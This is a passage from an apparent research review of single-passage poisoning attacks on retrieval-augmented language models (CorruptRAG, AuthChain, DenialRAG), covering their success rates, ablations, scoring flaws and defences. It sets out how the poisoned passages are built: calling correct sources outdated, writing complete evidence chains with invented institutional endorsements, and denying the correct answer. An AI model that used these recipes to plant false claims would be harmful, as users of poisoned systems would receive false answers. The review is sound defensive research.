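Rephrasing the query before the search had little effect on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On MS MARCO it cut the template's success rate from 92 to 74%, mostly by lowering the retrieval rate from 95 to 82%. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) repeated the test in *DenialRAG* on the rewritten version, with six generators and three datasets. Rephrasing lowered success by at most 11 points, and success rose slightly in five of the 18 combinations.

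The added instruction told the generator to ignore any instructions that came after it. It weakened prompt injection but not CorruptRAG, as one would expect, because CorruptRAG's text contains no instructions to ignore. A generator that repeats the planted claim is following the system prompt's instruction to answer from the retrieved passages.

Detection failed for a similar reason. GPT-4o-mini checked each retrieved passage for explicit instructions, and the system discarded the passages it flagged. On Natural Questions, this caught 95% of the injected commands but only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages. It caught no CorruptRAG passages on the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that their text doesn't work as an instruction. It shows at least that the detector checked for the wrong thing. They didn't test a detector for text that disparages other sources, though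 the template uses the same words every time and even a plain text search should find it.

In the CorruptRAG runs, the detector left only about 80% of clean passages unflagged, compared with 99% in the prompt injection runs. The clean passages should be nearly the same in both, so the detector is unlikely to have judged them so much worse. Four clean passages out of five is also 80%, which suggests a counting error.

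Correct knowledge expansion was the strongest of the four defences. GPT-4o-mini wrote five new passages supporting the correct answer to each target question, and the system retrieved ten passages instead of five. CorruptRAG lost less than a fifth of its successes on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO it kept success rates of 72 to 77%, while one-passage PoisonedRAG fell to 1% and 17% respectively. The paper's text overstates the defence's effect on PoisonedRAG by giving the HotpotQA figure of 1% for Natural Questions, where the table shows 14%.

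This defence can't be used as described, because the defender would have to know which questions the attacker had chosen and their correct answers, but it is useful as a stress test. With up to five extra passages contradicting the planted one, CorruptRAG still succeeded about four times in five. The extra passages may have had little effect because the planted passage already says that many outdated sources give the old answer, so retrieving several of them is consistent with its claim.

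Defences that use the model's own knowledge did better in tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, though results varied by model. AstuteRAG has the generator reconcile the retrieved passages with what it learned in training. It cut the rewritten CorruptRAG's success on Natural Questions from 82% to 4% with GPT-5.2 and from 79% to 20% with GPT-4o-mini, but only from 83% to 66% with GPT-5-mini. A prompt that encouraged the model to evaluate passages critically reduced the attack's success to 20% with GPT-5.2 but had almost no effect with Mistral-7B. The test favoured these defences because it included only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. A model can't check a company's internal records against its training this way.

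The attack's success also depends on how the system searches. On questions that each system answered correctly without an attack, Korn found that the rewritten CorruptRAG succeeded 81.9% of the time against an ordinary RAG system with GPT-5-mini. It succeeded 43.8% of the time when the same model could choose its own searches and repeat them, and 24.4% when the model wrote code to sort through about 2,600 passages on the topic. The code-writing system might have resisted better because it compared sources more carefully or because the planted passage was one in thousands, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

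### How the attack fared in later tests

CorruptRAG did worse in other researchers' tests than in the original paper. The table compares the rewritten version of CorruptRAG with one-passage PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. Each range runs from the most resistant generator to the least.

| Study | Generators | CorruptRAG, rewritten | PoisonedRAG, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Four GPT models | 85–95% | 52–69% |
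| *ToxicRAG* | Four small open-weight models | 73–77% | 30–46% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | Eight models | 44–83% | 33–68% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four open-weight models | 42–78% | 29–39% |

The two studies used different generators, which explains part of the drop, but the rate also fell for the two models they share. GPT-4o-mini gave the target answer 95% of the time in the original tests and 79% in the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, and GPT-4o fell from 85% to 44%. Zhurekbay and colleagues scored by substring matching, but this hardly changes the count for CorruptRAG. They also left out questions that the clean system got wrong, which probably matters more because a model that can find the right answer is harder to mislead.

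The ranking of the two attacks was far more stable than their success rates. Across all three datasets, the rewritten CorruptRAG beat one-passage PoisonedRAG in all 48 combinations of model and dataset that the three later papers tested.

The template did worse than the rewritten version in *ToxicRAG*, the only one of the three that includes it. It trailed in all 12 combinations, by 12 to 31 points, and also trailed PoisonedRAG in three. The comparison is flawed because the Natural Questions collection held fewer than 130 clean passages and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. Still, such a large, consistent gap makes it doubtful that the two versions are interchangeable, as they appeared to be with GPT models. Small models may be less likely to accept the template's awkward phrasing.

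### Does the generator prefer recent information?

Zhang and colleagues say that the discrediting claim exploits language models' tendency to trust recent information. They don't measure that tendency separately, and their ablations are poorly suited to finding it. If claims about age were what persuaded the generator, deleting an adjective about age should lower the attack's success more than deleting one about truth. On Natural Questions, deleting the template's age words lowered success by five and six points, and deleting its truth words lowered it by four and three, but these differences are too small to be meaningful with 100 questions.

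The test couldn't have found much because the researchers deleted only one age word at a time, and the remaining word still indicated which side was supposed to be newer. The attack also started at 97% success, where several cues may each be enough for it to work, so removing any one might barely lower the rate.

Several other explanations fit the same results. The passage claims that the other sources are wrong, which might work whatever their age. It also names and rejects the correct answer, and explicitly labels the false answer as correct. The ablations support putting the copied question first and indicate that the exact adjectives matter little, but none of them removes the claim that the other sources are wrong.

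The missing control is a passage with the same question and the same ending but without the claim about other sources. One-passage PoisonedRAG is the closest substitute in the paper. It pairs the question with a plain statement of the false answer, but its wording differs from CorruptRAG's in other ways. Korn's plain passage also lacks the copied question and is several times longer.

Experiments on other attacks have better controls. Zhao and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions. Passages that only asserted the false answer succeeded 55% of the time, and those that only denied the correct answer succeeded 64% of the time. Removing the denial from the passages of Zhurekbay and colleagues lowered the success rate by about 20 points on average across four models. Rejecting the correct answer seems to help, though how much depends on the model and the wording.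 Neither experiment isolates the effect of calling other sources outdated.

Testing four versions of the CorruptRAG passage would separate the explanations. The versions would either include or omit the claim that other sources are wrong, and either include or omit any mention of age. The test would use the same questions for all four, and a generator that the attack doesn't already fool nearly every time. Another test would keep the planted passage unchanged and add a recent date to the clean ones. If the generator follows whatever appears newest, the attack should then lose most of its advantage over PoisonedRAG.

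## AuthChain: one passage against questions that need several facts

CorruptRAG counters the clean passages by calling them outdated. AuthChain, which *One Shot Dominance* introduced in 2025, ignores them and makes the planted passage more convincing. The passage covers every fact the question depends on, inserts the false answer among them, and adds an endorsement from an institution. The attack was designed for multi-hop questions, like those in HotpotQA, which require combining two or more facts. Averaged over six generators, it succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions.

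### Why a lone passage fails

The researchers first describe an attack that fails. The correct answer to their example question is Kosovo, and the attacker plants one passage that names Nagorno-Karabakh instead. The researchers give three reasons why the generator still answers Kosovo. Several retrieved passages name Kosovo, and generators tend to give the answer that several passages repeat. The model also learned about Kosovo's declaration of independence in training, and models are more likely to follow text that agrees with what they have learned. Finally, the attacker has pasted the question into the passage, which makes it read unnaturally and, in the researchers' view, seem less credible.

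*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) independently supports the claim about repetition. The study gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about fictional people, buildings and events, so the models couldn't know the answer from training. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media account, the models generally favoured the government's. When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to it, although both copies came from the same account. The extra copy shifted the models' answer probabilities by 30 percentage points on average. Naming two accounts above a single table shifted them by only 6 points, so the repeated text matters much more than the number of sources behind it. An attacker with one passage faces this disadvantage whenever two or more clean passages give the correct answer.

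The claim about the pasted question is weaker, since the CorruptRAG experiments suggested that the copy helps with the generator. Passages that include the question do read less naturally, though. The AuthChain researchers measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model (here GPT-2) and is lower for more ordinary prose. It averaged 33 for AuthChain's passages, 70 for one-passage PoisonedRAG's, and 381 for those of HijackRAG, a prompt-injection attack also cut to one passage. The comparison doesn't include clean passages, so a defender can't use it to decide where to set a filter.

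### Building the passage

AuthChain uses GPT-4 to write the passage in three stages. In the first, the model splits the question into its intent (the kind of answer needed), its entities and the relations between them. The researchers' example is a question about a drug store company whose CEO is Warren Bryant. The intent is the state where the business operates, the entities are the drug stores, the CEO and Bryant, and the relations connect the stores to the CEO and the CEO to Bryant. GPT-4 then drafts a passage that supports the target answer and fits the intent.

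In the second stage, the model checks whether the draft covers all the entities and relations, and rewrites it if anything is missing. This took 1.3 rounds on average. The researchers call the result a chain of evidence, meaning someone could work through the whole question from this passage alone.

A single clean passage rarely contains all the facts a multi-hop question needs. One may name the company that Bryant runs and another the state where that company is based, which leaves the generator to connect them. AuthChain covers both steps in one passage, so unlike Dahal and Xiong's split-knowledge attack, it doesn't depend on a clean passage.

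The third stage adds a short statement in which a recognised institution confirms the target answer, with a recent or upcoming year attached. The researchers took the idea from social psychology's finding that people defer to authority, and hoped the statement would outweigh what the generator had learned in training.

In one published example, the question is about the French ace pilot and adventurer who flew the aircraft *L'Oiseau Blanc*. The correct answer is Charles Nungesser, and the target answer is Georges Guynemer, another French ace. The chain describes Guynemer's career and his supposed flight, and the endorsement is a claim that an aerospace federation confirmed it in 2025. Guynemer died in 1917, ten years before the aircraft's flight. The method requires only that the passage be fluent and complete, and doesn't check it against history.

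### What the chain and the endorsement each contribute

The researchers tested AuthChain with the same questions and settings as their one-passage PoisonedRAG reruns, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek-V3. They also planted the chain and the endorsement separately. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the six generators, with the retrieval rate in brackets.

| Planted text | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
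|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one passage | 59.5% (100%) | 44.8% (93%) | 56.2% (97%) |
| Chain only | 72.5% (99%) | 56.7% (89%) | 61.8% (93%) |
| Endorsement only | 77.3% (99%) | 58.0% (68%) | 55.2% (65%) |
| Chain and endorsement | 87.0% (98%) | 81.5% (91%) | 77.8% (94%) |

The full passage beat one-passage PoisonedRAG by 22 to 37 points, although the retriever returned it slightly less often. The advantage therefore comes from how the generators responded to the text. The averages cover six generators but only 100 questions, and the gaps are still well outside the sampling error for a sample of that size. AuthChain's results also varied less between models, from 74% to 90%, compared with 25% to 69% for PoisonedRAG.

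On MS MARCO and Natural Questions, whose questions mostly need a single fact, the endorsement alone reached the top five for only 68% and 65% of targets. Adding the chain raised this to 91% and 94%. On HotpotQA, the endorsement was retrieved almost as often without the chain, just as PoisonedRAG's texts were retrieved almost as often without the copied question.

Dividing the attack success rate by the retrieval rate gives the success rate once the passage is in the prompt. On MS MARCO, this was about 85% for the endorsement alone, 64% for the chain alone, and 90% for the full passage. On Natural Questions, the figures were about 85%, 66%, and 83%. So on these two datasets, the chain mostly helps the passage get retrieved, and the endorsement accounts for most of its success after that. On HotpotQA, both parts matter after retrieval, since the full passage succeeded 89% of the time and the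 endorsement alone 78%.

These conditional rates are estimates, and probably a little high for the endorsement. With Llama 3 70B on MS MARCO, the endorsement-only attack succeeded for 69 questions, but the retriever returned the planted text for only 68, so at least one target answer must have appeared without it. The questions for which a bare endorsement gets retrieved may also be easier targets than the rest.

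AuthChain's longer text may explain some of its lead. It allows about 130 words for a full passage, while the PoisonedRAG text has about 30 words after the question. Length probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since Korn's plain passage was almost as long and succeeded only about half the time once retrieved, although that experiment used a newer generator and a larger k.

Because AuthChain doesn't copy the question, it should depend less on the user's exact wording. Paraphrasing the questions lowered success by at most six points in any combination of model and dataset, and on HotpotQA success rose for four of the six models. The attack also doesn't need GPT-4 to write the passages. When an open model (Qwen2.5-32B or Llama 3 70B) wrote them instead, success on HotpotQA dropped by two to nine points.

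Replacing the Contriever retriever with BM25, which matches words, lowered GPT-3.5's attack success on HotpotQA from 90% to 79% but raised it from 74% to 83% on MS MARCO and to 84% on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that BM25 misses supporting documents for multi-hop questions because their wording differs from the question's, but losing clean documents ought to help an attacker. A simpler explanation is that BM25 returned the planted passage for only 82% of HotpotQA questions, down from 98% with Contriever, while on the other two datasets that rate rose to 98%.

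All these figures come from AuthChain's own designers, though *ToxicRAG*, a rival attack, has since been compared with a rerun of AuthChain.

### A false document outnumbered by correct ones

In the first half of the experiment on 118 HotpotQA questions, plain false documents quickly lost their effect against correct ones. In the second half, the researchers added an endorsement to the same false documents. The table gives the attack success rate as the share of text from correct documents increased.

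| Generator | False document | 50% correct | 67% correct | 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 37.6% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Endorsed | 71.7% | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 41.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4 | Endorsed | 55.4% | 40.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 17.9% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | Endorsed | 55.5% | 43.5% | 46.1% |

When three-quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer to about 3 of the 118 questions if the false document was plain, and to nearly half if it carried an endorsement. The sampling error is about nine percentage points either way, far smaller than that gap. Raising the share of correct documents from 67% to 75% didn't reduce the endorsed document's success against GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

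The researchers report only the shares of false and correct documents, but the proportions match one false document against one, two and three correct ones. If some mixtures contained more than one false document, repetition would have helped the attack. The more natural reading is that each contained only one, which makes this the clearest evidence of how a single planted passage performs when outnumbered.

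The experiment doesn't show which part of the endorsement worked, because the added text names an institution, gives a date and repeats the false answer. The institution probably matters. Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 of their models favoured information with a named source over information without one. In their tests, however, repetition outweighed a government source, while AuthChain's endorsed document still won nearly half the time when the correct answer appeared in up to three times as many documents. The results are compatible, since the endorsed document lost more often than it won at 75%, but the experiments measure different things. Schuster and colleagues attached neutral source labels to tables and had the models choose between two options. AuthChain's institution vouches for the answer itself, which is a stronger claim than having published it.

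### The earlier finding on chains of evidence

AuthChain builds on *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study by several of the same researchers. They borrowed the idea of a chain of evidence from criminal procedure, which requires evidence to be relevant to the case and its pieces to support one another. They collected 1,336 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, each with a text that covered the question's intent, entities and relations. Then they damaged the texts by removing key sentences or replacing specific entities with more general terms.

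Five models answered correctly 92.0% of the time when given a complete chain. Removing sentences from the chain lowered accuracy by 22.5 points, and blurring its entities lowered it by 16.3. Complete chains leading to a wrong answer were nearly as effective, misleading the models 85.4% of the time. That was about 21 points more often than false chains with sentences removed and 16 points more often than those with blurred entities. Adding irrelevant text until it made up three-quarters of the context lowered the success rate of complete false chains by less than 4 points.

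The comparison can't separate the effect of the chain's structure from the effect of having all the facts, because removing sentences from a chain also removes information. A generator that reads a text without a necessary fact has to fall back on its own knowledge, however coherent the rest of the text is. The study does show that complete passages work better than incomplete ones, though the size of the effect depends on the model. On HotpotQA with no irrelevant text, removing sentences cut the false chains' success from 86.5% to 52.2% with GPT-4, but only from 78.2% to 76.9% with Llama 2 13B.

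Chang and colleagues also rewrote PoisonedRAG's passages as chains and planted one per question. On HotpotQA this raised the attack's success rate from 69% to 79% with GPT-3.5 and from 49% to 62% with GPT-4. *One Shot Dominance* gives the same four figures for PoisonedRAG and for the chain alone, so the two papers probably report the same runs and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

True documents also benefit from being rewritten as complete chains. The AuthChain study rewrote 323 genuine supporting documents this way and mixed them with false documents written by GPT-4. With three-quarters of the documents false, the rewriting raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 60.7% to 75.7% and GPT-4o's from 79.7% to 88.2%. Someone who maintains a collection could therefore write important facts as self-contained passages. The earlier study tested a similar defence by adding true chains for the attacked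 questions, but this, like correct knowledge expansion, requires the defender to know which questions an attacker will choose.

### Two defences that examine the passages

The researchers then tested AuthChain against InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, two systems designed to cope with unreliable retrieval. Both change how the generator gets from the passages to an answer, without removing any passages before generation.

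*InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) starts from training questions with known answers. For each question, a language model gets the retrieved documents and the correct answer, and explains which documents are useful and how they lead to that answer. These explanations serve as examples in the generator's prompt or as data for training it further. The generator then writes its own explanation of the documents in its reply to each new question. This helps it ignore irrelevant documents, but a planted passage is highly relevant, and the method does not separately check whether a relevant document is true.

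AstuteRAG also uses the model's own knowledge. As described in *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the generator first writes a passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add. It then labels this passage and the retrieved ones by source and groups those that agree. It drops irrelevant passages, proposes an answer for each group, and picks the most reliable answer by comparing the sources and how well they confirm each other.

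Wang and colleagues built AstuteRAG for web search, where they found that roughly 70% of retrieved passages didn't contain the correct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave different answers with and without retrieval. When one of the two was right, it was the answer from the model's own knowledge 47.4% of the time and the answer from the retrieved text 52.6% of the time. AstuteRAG chose correctly in about 80% of these cases.

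The table shows how the two defences did against one planted passage, again averaged over the six generators.

| Attack | Dataset | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain | HotpotQA | 87.0% | 46.0% | 41.2% |
| AuthChain | MS MARCO | 81.5% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| AuthChain | Natural Questions | 77.8% | 41.0% | 29.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA | 59.5% | 35.5% | 15.7% |
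| PoisonedRAG | MS MARCO | 44.8% | 28.8% | 8.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 56.2% | 29.0% | 8.0% |

Both defences cut AuthChain's success by roughly half or more, but AuthChain still succeeded far more often than PoisonedRAG under both. AstuteRAG was the more effective defence. On Natural Questions, it removed about 86% of PoisonedRAG's successes and 62% of AuthChain's. The researchers think AuthChain resists AstuteRAG because of its endorsement, since AstuteRAG has the generator judge which source is more reliable. They think it resists InstructRAG because the chain gives the generator a good explanation to write. They tested only the full passage against the defences, so neither explanation has direct support.

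InstructRAG and AstuteRAG reduced AuthChain's success much more when the generator was GPT-4o than when it was GPT-3.5. On Natural Questions, its success rate with GPT-4o fell from 81% to 27% under InstructRAG and 23% under AstuteRAG. With GPT-3.5, it fell from 74% to 56% and 47%, respectively. This difference is consistent with Wang and colleagues' warning that AstuteRAG depends on models that follow instructions and reason well. So are the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, where AstuteRAG nearly eliminated CorruptRAG's success with GPT-5.2.

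The attack reduces accuracy by less than its success rates suggest. With GPT-4o and InstructRAG on Natural Questions, the system gave the target answer 27% of the time under attack, but its accuracy fell by 9 points, from 78% to 69%. Many of those target answers probably replaced answers that were already wrong. Under AstuteRAG, accuracy fell from 84% to 71%.

Substring matching could have inflated the success rates under the defences. If it had done so often, many replies would contain both the correct and the target answer, and the rates for the two answers would add up to more than 100%. The published rates never do, which suggests that such replies were rare or that the scoring covered only the final answer.

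### After three turns of conversation

In all the tests so far, the target question comes with no earlier conversation. Chatbot users often discuss a subject for a while before asking a question about it, so another test places three rounds of related conversation, written by a language model, before each target question. This test used only GPT-3.5.

| Dataset | AuthChain, alone → after conversation | PoisonedRAG | HijackRAG |
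|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90% → 61% | 69% → 27% | 57% → 48% |
| MS MARCO | 74% → 54% | 47% → 16% | 39% → 28% |
| Natural Questions | 74% → 57% | 54% → 24% | 40% → 29% |

AuthChain lost 17 to 29 points and PoisonedRAG 30 to 42. The researchers suspect that the conversation contained support for the correct answer, which would have the same effect as adding clean passages. HijackRAG lost only 9 to 11 points, perhaps because a command to give a particular answer doesn't have to convince the model that the answer is true, though it also started lower.

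A model wrote the conversations used in the experiment, and a real user might instead bring up misconceptions that help the attacker. The results also don't include retrieval rates. If the system searched with only the last question, the retriever would have returned the planted passage as often as before, and the whole drop would have come from the generator. If it searched with the entire conversation, the earlier turns could have kept some planted passages out of the top five.

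## DenialRAG and AdversarialCoT: how the target model changes the result

PoisonedRAG and AuthChain use passages that support the false answer without mentioning the correct one, while CorruptRAG passages mention the correct answer but describe it as outdated. DenialRAG, which Zhurekbay and colleagues published in August 2026, uses a passage that describes the correct answer as a mistake and explains how the mistake arose. The researchers compared it with four other one-passage attacks on eight language models, and the attack that worked best on one model often did worse than other attacks on another.

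### Naming the correct answer in order to reject it

An attacker has a reason to leave the correct answer out of the planted text, because the generator may recognise it from training and output it. Zou and colleagues saw some PoisonedRAG attacks fail when the planted text mentioned the correct answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the opposite idea, that a passage containing both answers and a reason to prefer the false one might lead the generator to the false answer before it compares the two itself.

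The attacker knows only the question, the correct answer and the target answer. They never query the system, and they add one passage of at most 100 words. Passages in the Wikipedia collections are about that long, so the planted passage doesn't stand out by its length.

A language model writes the passage in two steps. It first identifies the kind of answer the question asks for and extracts the names, dates and other details in the question, much as AuthChain does. It then writes a short encyclopedia-style text that states the false answer, includes those details, rejects the correct answer with a reason, and ends by restating the false answer with support from a record or institution. If the text lacks the false answer or the rejection of the correct one, the model writes it again. The attacker puts a copy of the question in front, which takes the planted text slightly over the 100-word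 limit if the passage is already that long.

In the paper's example, the question is how many episodes the fourth season of the TV series *Chicago Fire* has. The correct answer is 23 and the target answer is 24. The passage says that older summaries arrived at 23 by counting a two-part finale as one episode.

Zhurekbay and colleagues present DenialRAG as a break with earlier one-passage attacks, which they say avoid the correct answer or treat it only indirectly. That fairly describes PoisonedRAG and AuthChain but not CorruptRAG, whose template includes the correct answer. DenialRAG adds an explanation of the supposed error and grounds for rejecting the correct answer, which its passage presents as mistaken rather than outdated.

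### Five attacks on eight models

The experiment used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, all of which the system answered correctly without an attack. Contriever retrieved the top five passages for each question. The baseline attacks were one-passage PoisonedRAG, AuthChain, prompt injection and the rewritten CorruptRAG. The eight generators came from Mistral, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The researchers divided them into four cheaper models and four "frontier" models, although GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, is old for that label.

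The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three datasets. Each model's figures are based on 300 questions, so the sampling error is at most 6 points either way.

| Generator | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | Prompt injection | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67 | 85 | 49 | 77 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 79 | 87 | 72 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 73 | 87 | 80 | 85 |
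| GPT-5-mini | 47 | 60 | 88 | 77 | 74 |
| **Average, cheaper models** | 55 | 74 | 78 | 77 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 52 | 45 | 46 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 63 | 94 | 84 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 38 | 55 | 79 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43 | 44 | 37 | 52 | 52 |
| **Average, frontier models** | 43 | 49 | 58 | 65 | 53 |

Prompt injection had the highest success rate in 11 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, DenialRAG in 7, CorruptRAG in 3 and AuthChain in 1, and the other two were ties. DenialRAG had the highest rate on all three datasets only with Mistral-7B. Prompt injection did so with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, and CorruptRAG with GPT-5.5. Averaged over all eight models, CorruptRAG succeeded 71% of the time, and DenialRAG and prompt injection 68% each. These results support Zhurekbay and colleagues' conclusion that no attack is strongest everywhere.

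GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-flash resisted best, since no attack had an average success rate above 52% against either. GPT-5.5 held four of the attacks to 55% or less but gave CorruptRAG's false answer 79% of the time. GPT-5.2 was as easy to mislead as the cheaper models, with the same average success rate of 73% over the five attacks. The other three models therefore account for the entire gap between the two groups. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, did far better than GPT-5.2.

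DenialRAG lost the most from one group to the other, about 30 points, while CorruptRAG lost about 12. The researchers suggest that a stronger model can use what it learned in training to check a claim that the usual answer is a misconception. A claim that the usual answer is out of date is harder for it to check, because the newer fact might postdate its training. This explanation fits the results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but not those for GPT-4o, where DenialRAG beat CorruptRAG on every dataset, or DeepSeek-V4-flash, where the two were about equal.

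Zhao and colleagues found a similar split. When they replaced Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3 70B, the average success rate of prompt injection fell from 51% to 32%, while CorruptRAG's rose from 58% to 65%. The larger model followed injected commands less often but was no better at rejecting a supposed update. The two models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

### What the denial contributes

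Zhurekbay and colleagues tested which parts of the passage matter by removing or changing one part at a time and rerunning the attack on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash. The table gives the average success rate over the four models.

| Version of the passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 79.0% | 76.8% | 70.2% | 75.3% |
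| Denial cut to one sentence | 75.8% | 73.5% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Correct answer not named | 70.8% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 66.5% |
| Question's details left out | 69.5% | 67.2% | 59.0% | 65.3% |
| Denial moved to the end | 65.0% | 67.8% | 57.2% | 63.3% |
| No denial | 58.5% | 64.2% | 52.0% | 58.3% |

Removing the denial weakened the attack the most, by 17 points on average. The drop was 18 or 19 points with three of the models and 12 with DeepSeek-V4-flash, which was already the hardest of the four to mislead. Keeping the denial but not naming the correct answer weakened the attack by about 9 points, so the denial seems to work better when it names the answer the generator would otherwise give.

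In the researchers' tests, a single sentence denying the correct answer did nearly as well as DenialRAG's full explanation of why to reject it, losing about 3 points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 7 on MS MARCO. The explanation therefore plays a small role in these results, although the researchers conclude that it is why DenialRAG succeeds.

Their interpretation of the denial's position is also doubtful. They infer from the 12-point loss that the passage should settle the conflict early. But the denial is already the third of four parts in the full passage, so moving it to the end mainly changes how the passage finishes. The generator then reads a sentence about the correct answer last, whereas the original passage ended by restating the false one.

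Leaving out the question's details lowered the result by 10 points, which the paper attributes mostly to weaker retrieval. Its tables contain no retrieval rates, so the working formula can't separate the effect on retrieval from the effect on generation. The planted text still opened with a copy of the question, which is usually enough to get a passage retrieved, so much of the drop may have come from the generator.

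### Replies that mention both answers

Zhurekbay and colleagues score by substring matching, which is a particular problem for DenialRAG because its passage puts the correct and false answers side by side, and a careful generator may mention both. A reply that the season has 23 episodes and that one source wrongly gives 24 would count as a successful attack, although the user got the right answer. The researchers report neither a judge model nor human review of the replies, so the number of such cases is unknown.

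*Prevented is Not Protected* illustrates how large the error can be. In its HotpotQA runs with one PoisonedRAG passage, the gap between mentions and endorsements of the target answer widened under TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and has the model resolve conflicts. With TrustRAG, 60 of 100 replies contained the target answer, but the judge model classified only 11 as endorsing it and left ten undecided. The researchers also read the 20 replies in which the target answer had newly appeared under TrustRAG. In 14 of them, the system mentioned it only to question or reject it.

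DenialRAG's defence results may understate how well some defences work. With GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, all five attacks still had success rates of 60% or higher against TrustRAG, measured by substring matching, but many of the replies counted as successes could be rejections.

A comparison between papers suggests the same, though less clearly. Zhurekbay et al. and Zhao et al. both attacked Llama-3.1-8B with the same four older methods, one passage each, on the same three datasets. The table shows the averages.

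| Attack | Substring matching (Zhurekbay and colleagues) | Judge of endorsement (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 53% | 27% |
| AuthChain | 79% | 51% |
| Prompt injection | 87% | 51% |
| CorruptRAG | 72% | 58% |

The differences range from 14 to 36 points. Scoring is unlikely to explain all of this, because each group also generated its own planted texts and selected its own questions. But the question selection should have narrowed the differences, since Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the clean system answered correctly. Prompt injection shows the largest difference, as expected if models often quote the planted command while refusing to follow it. If they do, the 94% for prompt injection on GPT-5.2 is too high.

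Substring matching could also inflate the 17 points credited to the denial, since a passage that names both answers can lead the model to name both in its reply. The stricter test by Zhao and colleagues suggests that at least part of the effect is real. They wrote passages with an invented account of how an official record changed. On Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, these passages succeeded 60% of the time when they didn't mention the correct answer and 73% of the time when they denied it.

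### The model's own knowledge as a barrier

DenialRAG's tests of retrieval depth help separate the effect of the clean passages from that of the model's own knowledge. The tests used Natural Questions and two small models, and they always placed the planted passage in the prompt while varying the number of clean passages. With no clean passages, Mistral-7B gave the target answer 87% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 86%. With 19 clean passages, the figures were 93% and 83%. Moving the planted passage among the five positions of a top-five context made no clear difference either, with success rates between 89% and 95%.

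Clean passages therefore did almost nothing to stop this attack on these models. When the attack failed without a clean passage, the cause must have been the generator itself, which perhaps answered from its training or declined to answer. These are two of the easiest models to mislead, and the paper doesn't repeat the test on GPT-4o or GPT-5.5, where clean passages may matter more.

Defences that use the model's own knowledge had very uneven effects. The table gives DenialRAG's success rates in percent, again averaged over the three datasets. InstructRAG here was only an added prompt telling the generator to read the passages critically. AstuteRAG has the generator reconcile the passages with what it knows, and RobustRAG has it answer from separate groups of passages and then takes a vote among the answers.

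| Generator | No defence | Rephrased question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90 | 81 | 87 | 56 | 24 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 78 | 79 | 51 | 26 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85 | 76 | 48 | 49 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74 | 61 | 20 | 41 | 14 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 60 | 22 | 41 | 20 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52 | 46 | 23 | 26 | 7 | 51 |

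GPT-5.2 gave the false answer to 69% of the questions without a defence and to 8% with AstuteRAG. It could evidently reject most of the planted claims, but didn't do so until the system made it compare its sources. A simple instruction to be critical cut GPT-5-mini's rate of false answers to 20%, while AstuteRAG's longer procedure left it at 64%.

The barrier exists only for facts the model has learned. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared HotpotQA with NeoQA, whose questions concern fictional content that no model could have met in training. Without any retrieved text, Llama-3.1-8B answered 37% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and 3% of the NeoQA ones. With no attack, TrustRAG discarded 91% of the documents retrieved for NeoQA, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. On HotpotQA it discarded 13%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Nearly all the one-passage experiments use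 old, public question sets, so they overstate how well defences of this kind work.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested AI agents that solve security challenges using a collection of write-ups, to which the researchers had added false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some false claims that Opus 4 accepted, which the paper attributes to the newer model's stronger knowledge or reasoning. Other claims still misled the newer model. When an attack failed, the agent had often found and read the false write-up but rejected it after reasoning about it.

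### AdversarialCoT: a passage that imitates the model's reasoning

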